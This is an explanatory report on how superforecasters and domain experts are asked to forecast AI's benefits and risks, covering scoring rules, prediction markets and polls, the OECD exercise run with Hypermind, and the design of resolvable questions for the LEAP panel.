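# Estimating the benefits and risks of AI with superforecasters and domain experts

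## Who the forecasters are and what they are asked

Governments and research institutes now commission forecasts about artificial intelligence, such as the probability that AI causes a disaster by a given year or the share of working hours it will assist. They usually ask two groups, though neither has quite the right background for the task. Domain experts build AI systems, study their economics or work on AI policy. Superforecasters are generalists whose past forecasts, mostly on short-run political and economic questions, were among the most accurate in scored tournaments.

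### Why ask for a number

There is little evidence about where AI is heading, and experts interpret it differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the policy research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found few settled forecasts against which to check anyone's judgement, and they found that colleagues with similar training and the same data still disagreed sharply about timing and risk. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts how much of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI had discovered. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%, so the answer an official gets from a single specialist will depend mostly on which specialist they consult.

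Probabilities make the disagreement visible, though they don't remove it. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued that policy debates about AI already rest on probabilities. People who hold hearings on a risk must think it is big enough to matter, but they rarely say how big. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and Karger wants a similar running record for risks of this kind.

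Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind most of the research on superforecasters, told a conference in June 2026 that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He said eminent people like such phrases because, if they commit to a number, "the best they can do is tie", and they may lose face. Vague wording can have serious consequences. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of a successful invasion of Cuba at roughly 30%, and their report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took the phrase to mean something better.

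Researchers can test whether a forecast like "37%" is falsely precise by rounding forecasts and checking whether accuracy suffers. When Mellers and others rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest tenth, the forecasts became significantly less accurate, so the finer distinctions carried information. But that test used political questions that were resolved quickly, so it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from a 3% chance. Karger concedes that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

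### Where superforecasters come from

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about almost everything that mattered (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*), so he began collecting predictions he could check. He gathered about 29,000 from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*) and published the results in 2005. Harford repeats the popular summary that the experts barely beat dart-throwing chimpanzees.

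Tetlock himself thinks it goes too far to say the experts were guessing at random. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe the 2005 findings more carefully. Most questions ran for one, three or five years. Experts working inside their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and on matters such as leadership changes they had trouble beating forecasts that simply extrapolated past frequencies. The study also gave its experts little reason to excel, because Tetlock promised them anonymity and named no winners.

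The next round was a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran from 2011 to 2015 in response to a National Academy of Sciences report urging the agencies to track how accurate their analysts' forecasts were. Five university teams competed to produce the best probabilities on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions.

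The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock founded with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Each year it took the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. The main finding of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* is that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions over two successive years. Some experts whom the project consulted had thought the superforecasters were lucky and would soon fall back towards the average.

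The label has since widened a little. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that Murphy and colleagues run, also accepts people who later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Hypermind, a forecasting company that worked with the Good Judgment Project, recruits an equivalent group that it calls champion forecasters.

### How to score a probability

IARPA scored the contest with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

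The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and reports *q*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what she reports, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.21. Reporting 100% to sound confident raises it to 0.30.

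Published Brier scores come on two scales, which causes confusion even among specialists. The original version also adds the squared gap for the event *not* happening, so a yes-or-no question scores between 0 and 2, double its score on the simpler scale. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) uses the original version, which gives a correct 75% forecast 0.125 instead of 0.0625. The 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues sets out the two-sided formula but then prints 0.16 for a correct 60% forecast, where the formula gives 0.32. Scores from two exercises are directly comparable only if they use the same scale.

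Calibration is a narrower quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. Judging this takes many forecasts, and good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. She lacks what statisticians call "resolution", the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. In the rest of this text, "resolution" instead means settling a question by what happened, under criteria that its writers fixed in advance.

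### What the record covers

The superforecasters' advantage is well supported on the tournament's own questions. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared 139 superforecasters with 430 other forecasters on 136 questions from the tournament's last season, when both groups worked in teams. The superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.156 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, and the other group's scored 0.203.

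Superforecasters earned their record in a tournament of mostly short-range questions. Half of the questions lasted 82 days or less, and the middle half ran from 40 to 153 days. An exercise that asks in 2024 about the world of 2030 looks more than twenty-five times as far ahead as the median question did. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, credits superforecasters only with accuracy "over short time horizons". Frequent updating predicted accuracy better than any other habit that Mellers and colleagues measured, and tournament forecasters could revise their answers every day as news came in. A panellist who answers a question about 2040 once, in a single survey, cannot update that answer.

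Evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to check. Tetlock and Karvetski's paper is a rare exception, scoring forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and the generalists were not superforecasters, since nobody had yet identified any. Still, the split result is a reason to doubt that a general rule can settle whom to trust. Knowing the subject sometimes helps a great deal, but nobody has shown in advance whether it does for AI.

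Organisers pick domain experts by different criteria. Tetlock and Karvetski counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. LEAP looks for highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and influential policy specialists, the people a government would be most likely to consult. These experts may forecast very well or very badly, and there is usually no track record to show which.

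### Markets, polls and surveys

Most exercises report a crowd forecast, one probability computed from the answers of many people. If one person says 40% and another 10%, the simplest crowd forecast is their average, 25%. Combining answers helps because people know different things and their random errors partly cancel. Combining them does not remove errors that everybody shares, which is a worry for a panel whose members have all read the same papers.

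A prediction market gets its crowd forecast from trading. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.30 implies a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. When there are few traders, a buyer may not find a seller, so some markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The Good Judgment Project used one with play-money contracts worth up to $100, and buying 100 shares in a new yes-or-no market raised the price from $50 to $59.87.

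In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities instead of trading. An algorithm combines the forecasts, and each person gets an accuracy score once the question resolves. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the first large experiment to compare prediction polls with prediction markets, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other and used 261 events. Market prices beat the plain average of the polls, but team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for over- or underconfidence. The polls' lead was largest in the early days of long-running questions, and nearly all AI questions are now at that stage. Atanasov and colleagues later tested a market with an automated market maker and found that choosing good forecasters mattered much more than choosing between the two systems,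 which showed no significant difference.

In an opinion survey, people also say what they expect, but nobody scores their answers, and often nobody could. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would reach a high level of general intelligence. Katja Grace and colleagues have put similar questions to AI researchers on a much larger scale. These surveys are cheap and show the spread of opinion, but small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for a similar-sounding milestone, the full automation of labour, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of a single definition can shift the estimate by ten to fifteen years.

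The exercises that this report follows most closely mix these forms. LEAP sends out a questionnaire every month, like a survey, but many of its questions will resolve, so its organisers can score the panel as they would in a poll. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, superforecasters and experts (89 and 80 by Williams's count) argued with each other for months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP and ran the XPT, later brought together 22 people with opposed views of AI risk for a longer argument. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, planned to compare AI experts with superforecasters in the exercise it commissioned from Hypermind.

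| Date | Organiser | Who took part | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Four groups of experts | When high-level machine intelligence would arrive, how soon superintelligence would follow, and the risks |
| 2022 and 2023 | Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | When machines would outperform humans at every task; when labour would be fully automatic |
| June–October 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute (XPT) | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Catastrophe and human extinction, from AI and other causes, at dates up to 2100 |
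| By 2024 | Forecasting Research Institute | 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical | AI risk by 2100, and earlier events that might change their minds |
| 2024 | OECD, with Hypermind | AI experts and champion forecasters, along with Hypermind's AI forecasting system | Benefits and risks of AI by 2030 |
| Since June 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | AI progress, its use in science and at work, and its wider effects, mostly by 2030 and 2040 |

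### The steps of an exercise

It is tempting to begin with whatever forecasters find interesting. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Collaborative Intelligence*, recommends involving the decision-maker from the moment the questions take shape, and Karger likewise told the 2026 conference that researchers should start from what policymakers care about. An exercise on those lines runs as follows:

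1. The commissioning body names the decision it faces and what it would need to know.
2. Question writers turn this into specific questions, each with a deadline and criteria for settling it.
3. The organisers recruit a panel of domain experts and a panel of superforecasters.
4. Panellists give their probabilities and their reasons, and in some exercises they revise them after reading what others wrote.
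5. Analysts combine each panel's answers into a crowd forecast.
6. They compare the two panels and try to find out why they differ.
7. The commissioning body uses the probabilities in its decision, often years before the events.
8. As the questions resolve, the organisers score both panels.

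## How Hypermind runs a forecast, and its exercise for the OECD

Hypermind started in 2000 as NewsFutures, a public prediction market that Emile Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick built in the United States and opened first in France. In 2012 Tetlock asked the company to bring its knowledge of markets to the Good Judgment Project. Hypermind bases its current method on that project's discovery of superforecasters. It finds such people and asks them its clients' questions.

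### An open market and the panel drawn from it

The company launched its current prediction market in 2014. Anyone can join for free, and the best forecasters win prizes funded by sponsors and clients. In *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, an ActuIA interview that marked the opening of a 2021 contest on AI progress, Servan-Schreiber said the market constantly brings in new talent for a panel of several hundred elite forecasters. Hypermind pays these "champions" solely according to how well they forecast.

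Atanasov and colleagues found that markets and polls were equally good at identifying elite forecasters, so a market is probably a reasonable way to choose people even though they will later state probabilities directly. Like the tournament, though, the market has a short horizon. It opened in 2014, so by 2024 its results couldn't yet identify who was good at forecasting fifteen years ahead.

A client can buy a daily feed of the market's forecasts, put its own questions to the panel, or add its own forecasters and compare them with the champions. The last option matters most to a government with its own experts.

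Servan-Schreiber's argument for asking a crowd draws on a piece of algebra that he credits to the social scientist Scott Page. If *c* is the average of a set of forecasts *f* and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0), then

(*c* − *o*)² = average of (*f* − *o*)² − average of (*f* − *c*)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of opinion. Suppose one person says 10%, another says 40%, and the event doesn't happen. Their errors are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085. The spread is 0.0225, so the crowd's forecast of 25% has an error of 0.0625. The crowd is never worse than its average member, and the gap grows as members disagree more. But disagreement doesn't make the crowd more accurate, since two people who both said 25% would also have produced an error of 0.0625.

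### Forecasting on Prescience

Hypermind developed its prediction poll, Prescience, after joining a second IARPA programme in 2017, on combining human and machine forecasts. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest public description of how Prescience works. The researchers used it for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They chose a poll over a prediction market because many health workers have never traded anything and would struggle to express a belief as a purchase.

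A participant sees a question with its possible answers and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%. The platform shows her the crowd's forecast only after she has made her own, so the crowd doesn't influence her first forecast. She can then revise it as often as she likes, post her reasons and argue with others in a forum.

For each day a question was open, the platform compared the score of each participant's latest forecast with the median score of the other participants. Participants gained points for beating the median and lost points for falling short. For days before they entered a question, they received the median score, which was worth zero points. They therefore had no reason to guess at questions they knew nothing about, and good reason to enter early when they thought they could beat the median.

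Prescience computes the crowd forecast much as the polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* did. The algorithm gives more weight to people with good records and to those who update often. It keeps only the most recent 30% of forecasts, takes their weighted average, and moves the result closer to 0% or 100% to correct for underconfidence. Participants saw only the plain average of the latest 30%, because Sell and colleagues wanted them to know roughly where the crowd stood without showing them its best estimate.

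### The disease forecasts of 2019 and 2020

The Johns Hopkins project is the closest precedent for what the OECD planned, since specialists and champions answered the same questions on the same platform. It ran from January 2019 to March 2020. The organisers recruited health workers through professional networks and ProMED-mail, a newsletter on infectious disease with more than 80,000 subscribers, and Hypermind invited its own forecasters. The 562 volunteers made 10,750 forecasts on 61 questions about 19 diseases. They forecast, for example, how many US states would report high flu activity or how many cases an outbreak would reach. The prizes were small, with $599 for first place in each of the two six-month rounds.

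Most participants forecast badly. The table covers the 54 questions that the organisers posted after Hypermind's forecasters had received their invitations.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average participant | 0.466 |
| Equal probability for every answer still possible ("chance") | 0.465 |
| Plain average of all participants | 0.331 |
| Plain average of the latest 30% of forecasts | 0.276 |
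| Full algorithm | 0.245 |

The average participant did no better than someone who spread the probability evenly over the answers. A plain average of the participants' forecasts achieved about three-fifths of the full algorithm's improvement over the average participant. Only six individuals beat the plain average, and nobody beat the algorithm. Three-quarters of the project's questions asked for a range, and the organisers scored these with a version of the Brier score that penalises near misses less. These figures therefore aren't comparable with those from the IARPA tournament.

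The results give much less evidence about which group forecast better. Public health professionals made up 54% of the participants and people from other health fields 15%, while 31% reported no health background. Only 11 of Hypermind's 132 champions worked in health. Sell and colleagues concluded that both subject knowledge and general forecasting skill seemed to help, but they published no separate score for either group. Their evidence is the final top ten, which contained four public health professionals, three people from other health fields and three champions with no health background.

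Five of the ten were champions, although champions made up less than a quarter of the participants. Public health professionals took fewer places than their share of the crowd. Two of the five champions also had a health background, and one of them, a public health professional, came first. That is a striking result for a group of 11 and fits the idea that the best forecaster has both kinds of skill, but it rests on two people. A leaderboard built on daily points probably also rewards persistence, and experienced forecasters may have more of it than busy epidemiologists.

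Servan-Schreiber told ActuIA in an interview that individual experts' predictions in this project were generally no more reliable than random ones. The published figure of 0.466 doesn't establish that, because it is an average over all participants, including the champions and the amateurs. The experts alone may have done better or worse. In 2021, Sell and colleagues cited a manuscript that would have answered this question, *Comparing forecasting skill and domain expertise for policy-relevant crowd-forecasting*, as "in preparation". A search by title finds no published version.

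Some of the project's difficulties also apply to AI. The organisers found writing the questions the hardest part. They voided six because the wording or the outcome was unclear, and later wished that some of the answer ranges had gone higher. Forecasters seemed to do better where official case counts were frequent and reliable, but few countries publish such counts, and the places without them need forecasts most. Early in the pandemic, the crowd correctly predicted the explosive spread of Covid-19. That period also showed why it is useful to keep generalists on the panel, since public health professionals may have no time to forecast in an emergency, while the champions and people in other health fields can carry on.

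The median disease question closed after about a month, so participants soon learned how they had done. The OECD wanted forecasts for 2030.

### The OECD's list of benefits and risks

The OECD set up its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023. Its chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. The group's first task was to decide which possible futures governments should consider.

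In August 2023 the secretariat sent members a survey of 131 items, covering 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 policy solutions. Members rated each item from 0 to 10 on importance and again on "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it, according to the OECD's (2024) summary of the group's second meeting. The importance rating had to reflect both the size of an effect and its probability, so an 8 could mean either a moderate harm that is almost certain or an enormous one that is unlikely. A probability forecast gives the probability separately from the size of the effect.

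When members saw the early results that September, some thought respondents had given higher scores to the dangers they already knew about. Others pointed out that the survey covered impact far more than speed, even though a society can adapt more easily to gradual change than to sudden change. The secretariat replied that it would run "super forecasting" exercises with more attention to time horizons.

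By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and had settled on a list of 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. A draft report listed ten of each as priorities. The OECD published the report that November as *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. Its priority benefits include faster scientific progress and higher productivity. Its priority risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation that harms democracy, concentration of power, and accidents in critical systems.

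### From the list to a forecast

The OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which helps governments prepare for large changes, hired Hypermind in 2024 for its forecasting exercise. According to the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, the unit runs such exercises to help governments judge how probable different changes are and set priorities among them.

Rafał Kierzenkowski, the unit's senior counsellor, described the plan to the expert group on 25 June 2024. According to the OECD summary of that meeting, the exercise would produce "high-level probabilistic forecasts" of the benefits and risks the group had identified. Members would receive an invitation to take part in July. The unit would then compare their answers with those of a crowd of superforecasters, and the results would also show how far the experts disagreed. Because the method was new to the OECD, Kierzenkowski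 presented the exercise as an experiment to find out whether such forecasts were useful for governing AI.

The design had a clear advantage over the importance ratings because two groups with different backgrounds would put probabilities on the same list. But the experts had spent a year drawing up and ranking the risks they were now asked to forecast, and some of them had already warned that familiarity was inflating the scores. A panel of outsiders is a reasonable check on that. Hypermind sells access to its champions, which gives it a commercial interest in how they compare with a client's experts, so the comparison would be more convincing if somebody else could examine the data.

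Under the plan, the question writers would also have to do a lot of work to turn topics such as "concentration of power" into events that either happen or don't. It is unclear from the June summary whether the forecasts were to cover all 59 benefits and risks or only the twenty priorities.

### What the OECD and Hypermind published

The exercise contributed to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on 15 and 16 October 2024, where governments discussed the future of AI governance. In its company history, Hypermind writes that the results appeared in the OECD's "Futures of Global AI Governance" report. Hypermind's *Learn more about the science of collective intelligence* gives the report's full title, *Futures of Global AI Governance: Co-Creating an Approach for Transforming Economies and Societies*, but none of its figures. Searches by title and subject found no public copy of the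 full report, and none of its forecasting questions or probabilities.

They turn up no comparison between the experts and the superforecasters either. Hypermind's account describes the published results as a combination of its champions' forecasts and those of its own AI forecasting system, and doesn't mention the experts. Too few experts may have replied, the OECD may have kept their answers for internal use, or Hypermind may have left them out of a short promotional text. The omission is not evidence that the experts forecast badly, or that they agreed or disagreed with the champions.

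The OECD's own accounts of the October meeting focus on scenarios, descriptions of possible futures without probabilities. The OECD (2024) built four of them by asking whether global governance makes AI safe and responsible and whether it spreads access to the benefits. In the best scenario it does both, in the worst it does neither, and in each of the other two it achieves one at the expense of the other. The OECD web page on the meeting describes these scenarios as the structure of the discussion and doesn't mention forecasts.

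The expert group met again on 14 November 2024. Schönstein reviewed its first year and told members that their scenarios had been a key input to the October meeting, but the OECD's (2025) summary contains nothing about the forecasting exercise. Members also asked how the group should handle its internal disagreements. One expert suggested collecting everyone's opinions and showing the distribution instead of seeking a consensus, which was much of the purpose of the July exercise.

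The OECD has remained interested in the technique. In January 2026, Kierzenkowski presented crowd forecasting and Hypermind's AI system to a European Union committee as innovative methods (*Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics*, 2026). His example of crowd forecasting was Glimt, a Swedish government platform where volunteers forecast the war in Ukraine. His slides left out the 2024 forecasts on AI. A month later, the OECD published new scenarios for AI in 2030, again without probabilities.

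Even a full comparison in 2024 could have shown only how far apart the two groups were, because nobody could yet know which was closer to the truth. The groups can be scored as the questions resolve, but outsiders could do this only if the OECD or Hypermind released the exact questions, the resolution criteria and each group's probabilities.

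## Turning a benefit or a risk into a question that can be settled

Most worries about AI start out too vague to forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a question awaiting review on a public forecasting site, had a ten-year limit and a link to a news story but no other detail. Two people could agree completely about the future and still give different probabilities, because one would count a war in which both sides used AI to choose targets and the other wouldn't. A commenter suggested asking instead what percentage of countries would adopt AI regulations to prevent such an event. That would be much easier to settle, but forecasters would then be predicting regulation instead of the catastrophe.

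A usable question specifies an event or quantity, a threshold if needed, a deadline, the source used to determine the answer, and how to resolve borderline cases. Forecasters call these the resolution criteria.

Questions about AI-caused disasters set very different thresholds. The blog post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes a question from the prediction market Manifold about AI directly causing $1 billion of damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP panellists considered an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is half the number of deaths but 100 times the financial damage. If an AI error closed a port and cost $5 billion without killing anyone, it could meet Manifold's threshold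 but not LEAP's, so the two probabilities aren't directly comparable.

The best source for settling a question is usually an organisation that would publish the answer anyway, with a fallback in case it stops. One LEAP question is about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for which the research group Epoch AI reports scores. If Epoch stops reporting them, at least three experts from outside the panel will help settle the question. If a model was trained on the problems, Murphy and colleagues may adjust or reject its score.

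Some borderline cases need human judgement. Another LEAP question is whether AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. Minor help, such as checking spelling, shouldn't count, so five specialists will vote on whether the AI-assisted part was original and important, and whether it would probably have been impossible without AI. The answer is "no" unless the Clay Institute has credibly reported a solution, so a correct proof that the institute hadn't yet recognised by the deadline wouldn't count.

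*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a standing "resolution council" to judge questions that no source can settle. This would let organisers ask about more of the things that matter, but forecasters would then have to predict how the council will rule as well as what will happen.

### From "more cyberattacks" to a sum of money

The OECD's expert group listed more sophisticated cyberattacks among its priority risks. This risk is hard to measure by counting attacks, because people disagree about what counts as one and many victims don't report them. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, comprehensive and reliable data on cybercrime still do not exist.

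Money is easier to track. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the losses that victims report to it each year, and LEAP uses this series. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of $20.877 billion for 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. A full question on these lines might read:

> What total losses will the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center report for 2030? The answer is the total in the first annual report that covers that year, not adjusted for inflation or later revisions. If the FBI has not published a total by the end of 2031, three outside specialists in crime statistics will estimate it.

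The question includes a sentence about revisions because the FBI warns that its figures may change as investigations proceed. An official who wants a single probability can add a threshold and ask for the chance that losses exceed $50 billion.

This question is easy to settle, but most of the losses it counts come from crimes other than sophisticated cyberattacks. Online fraud makes up about 85% of the losses, and fake investments alone account for $8.6 billion. Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays, accounts for only $32 million, or about 0.15% of the total. The FBI leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims give no figure. An attack that shut several hospitals for a week might therefore add almost nothing to the total.

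The total doesn't isolate losses involving AI either. The FBI labels some complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million in 2025, but the label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It may therefore miss people who lost money to a cloned voice without realising it was cloned.

The FBI's total also depends on how many victims report their losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that true losses in 2025 were more than seven times the reported ones. If a publicity campaign persuaded more victims to come forward, the total would rise even if crime did not. The series is a reasonable choice for someone worried about fraud against ordinary people, but a concern about power grids needs a different question.

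### From "better health" to years of life

Better health is just as vague. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP panellists forecast two measures of health: US life expectancy and the combined number of deaths worldwide from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria.

Life expectancy here means *period* life expectancy, which is how long a newborn would live on average if the death rates of that year applied throughout her life. It was about 79 years in the United States in 2023. It isn't a prediction about today's babies, who may benefit from medicine that doesn't exist yet, and it moves with current events. It fell during the Covid-19 pandemic and then recovered, so a bad year at the deadline could hide decades of slow improvement. Averaging over three years reduces this problem:

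> What will average US period life expectancy at birth be, for both sexes combined, from 2049 to 2051? The answer is the mean of the three annual figures that the National Center for Health Statistics first publishes as final. If the center stops publishing them, the answer uses the United Nations' estimates instead.

Deaths from named diseases are closer to what a new drug or vaccine might change, but they raise other difficulties. A person with HIV who dies of tuberculosis could count under either disease, or under both if the question writer adds two published totals. Many poor countries do not record every cause of death, so global figures are estimates, and statisticians revise those for past years when their methods improve. A forecast of a 50% fall since 2023 should therefore be judged using figures for 2023 and the later year from the same publication.

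Neither question requires AI to have caused the improvement. Nobody could say in 2050 how many extra months of life came from AI and how many from less smoking, so people would probably disagree about how to settle a question that depended on the answer.

### Soon or important

A question about life expectancy in 2050 is worth asking, but the organisers will have to wait a quarter of a century to score the forecasts. Questions about extinction by 2100 are worse, since most of the panel will be dead by then and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened. Questions about AI test scores can be settled sooner, but a higher score is not itself a harm. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a question about Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. That question was settled within about a year, with the best AI score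 up from 35% to 82%.

Early indicators are an attempt to connect the two. An early indicator is an event or measurement that settles soon and should change what people believe about a distant outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system carries out a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country. If that happened, she would raise her 5% to 13%, and if it didn't, she would lower it to 3%. Her numbers are consistent, because

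0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%.

The blackout is a useful indicator for her because the two answers would lead her to such different beliefs. If she would stay at 5% either way, she would learn nothing about catastrophe from the answer, however easy the question was to settle. In *Introducing LEAP*, one of the panel's organisers calls questions that expose the crux of a disagreement "cruxy" and argues that their answers are especially worth having.

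LEAP offers many possible indicators because Murphy and colleagues ask about inputs to AI, such as investment and electricity, as well as capabilities, adoption and effects on society. Investment might rise years before employment changes. But forecasters still have to judge how an indicator is linked to the final outcome. Organisers can check in 2030 whether the blackout happened, but not whether 13% was the right response to it. A panel could forecast test scores very accurately and still be wrong about what they mean for human survival.

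### Gradual gains and sudden losses

Benefits usually arrive as gradual changes in a quantity, such as small yearly rises in income or lifespan. Many of the most serious risks are single events that either happen or don't. Forecasters can give one probability for an event, but for a quantity they need to give a distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is.

LEAP approximates the distribution with three numbers. A panellist gives a median, which she thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and a 25th and a 75th percentile. If her 75th percentile for life expectancy is 85, she sees a 25% chance of a higher figure. The organisers score each number with a penalty that depends on the direction of the error. For the 75th percentile, each year by which the result exceeds her number adds 0.75 points to her penalty, and each year by which it falls short adds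 0.25. A result of 89 would give her a penalty of 3 points, and a result of 81 would give her 1. Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports her true 75th percentile, so she does best by answering honestly, as she would under the Brier score.

A forecast of only three numbers gives little information about extreme outcomes. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to estimate the rest of the distribution, but warn that it may be less reliable at the ends. A participant quoted in *AI Forecasting One Year In* complained that Hypermind's answer form limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made some forecasters look more certain than they were.

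The difference in form can bias a comparison of benefits and risks. In these exercises a catastrophe has to kill more than 10% of the people alive, so a disaster that killed 5%, about 400 million people, would not count. A catastrophe also has to be AI-related to count as an AI catastrophe, while life expectancy includes gains that AI had nothing to do with. Both choices make AI look better. Reporting only the median benefit makes it look worse, because a median ignores how large the largest gains are. If a panellist raised her most optimistic outcome from a life expectancy of 95 to 150, her median wouldn't change.

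A common unit makes benefits and risks slightly easier to compare. A 1% chance of losing 10% of 8 billion people is, on average, 8 million deaths, which an official can compare with the number of lives that better medicine might save. It also helps to ask about both benefits and risks as probabilities of events and as quantities. Organisers could ask for the probability that life expectancy passes 90 by 2050, and for a distribution of the number of deaths that AI causes each year. LEAP's cybercrime question already treats a risk as a quantity.

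### Slow and rapid progress

The size of a benefit or risk may depend on how capable AI becomes. LEAP therefore asks its panellists for conditional forecasts, which assume that something else has happened. For example, they estimate cybercrime losses once assuming slow AI progress by the end of 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues describe these two scenarios, and a moderate one, in about three pages.

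| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | AI helps people make rapid but incremental advances | AI cuts years of research to days, weeks or months |
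| Novels | Drafts need heavy rewriting | Publishers can release drafts after normal editing | AI writes novels of prize-winning quality |
| Household robots | Robots load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do this in any US home as well as most people | Robots do this anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how people use it. A capability counts only if AI is roughly as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's pay in 2025 for the same time. If progress is rapid in software but slow in robotics, panellists have to choose the scenario that matches best overall. Yarrow Bouchard, in a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that many specialists don't expect by 2030. There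 is no scenario for panellists who expect less progress than that.

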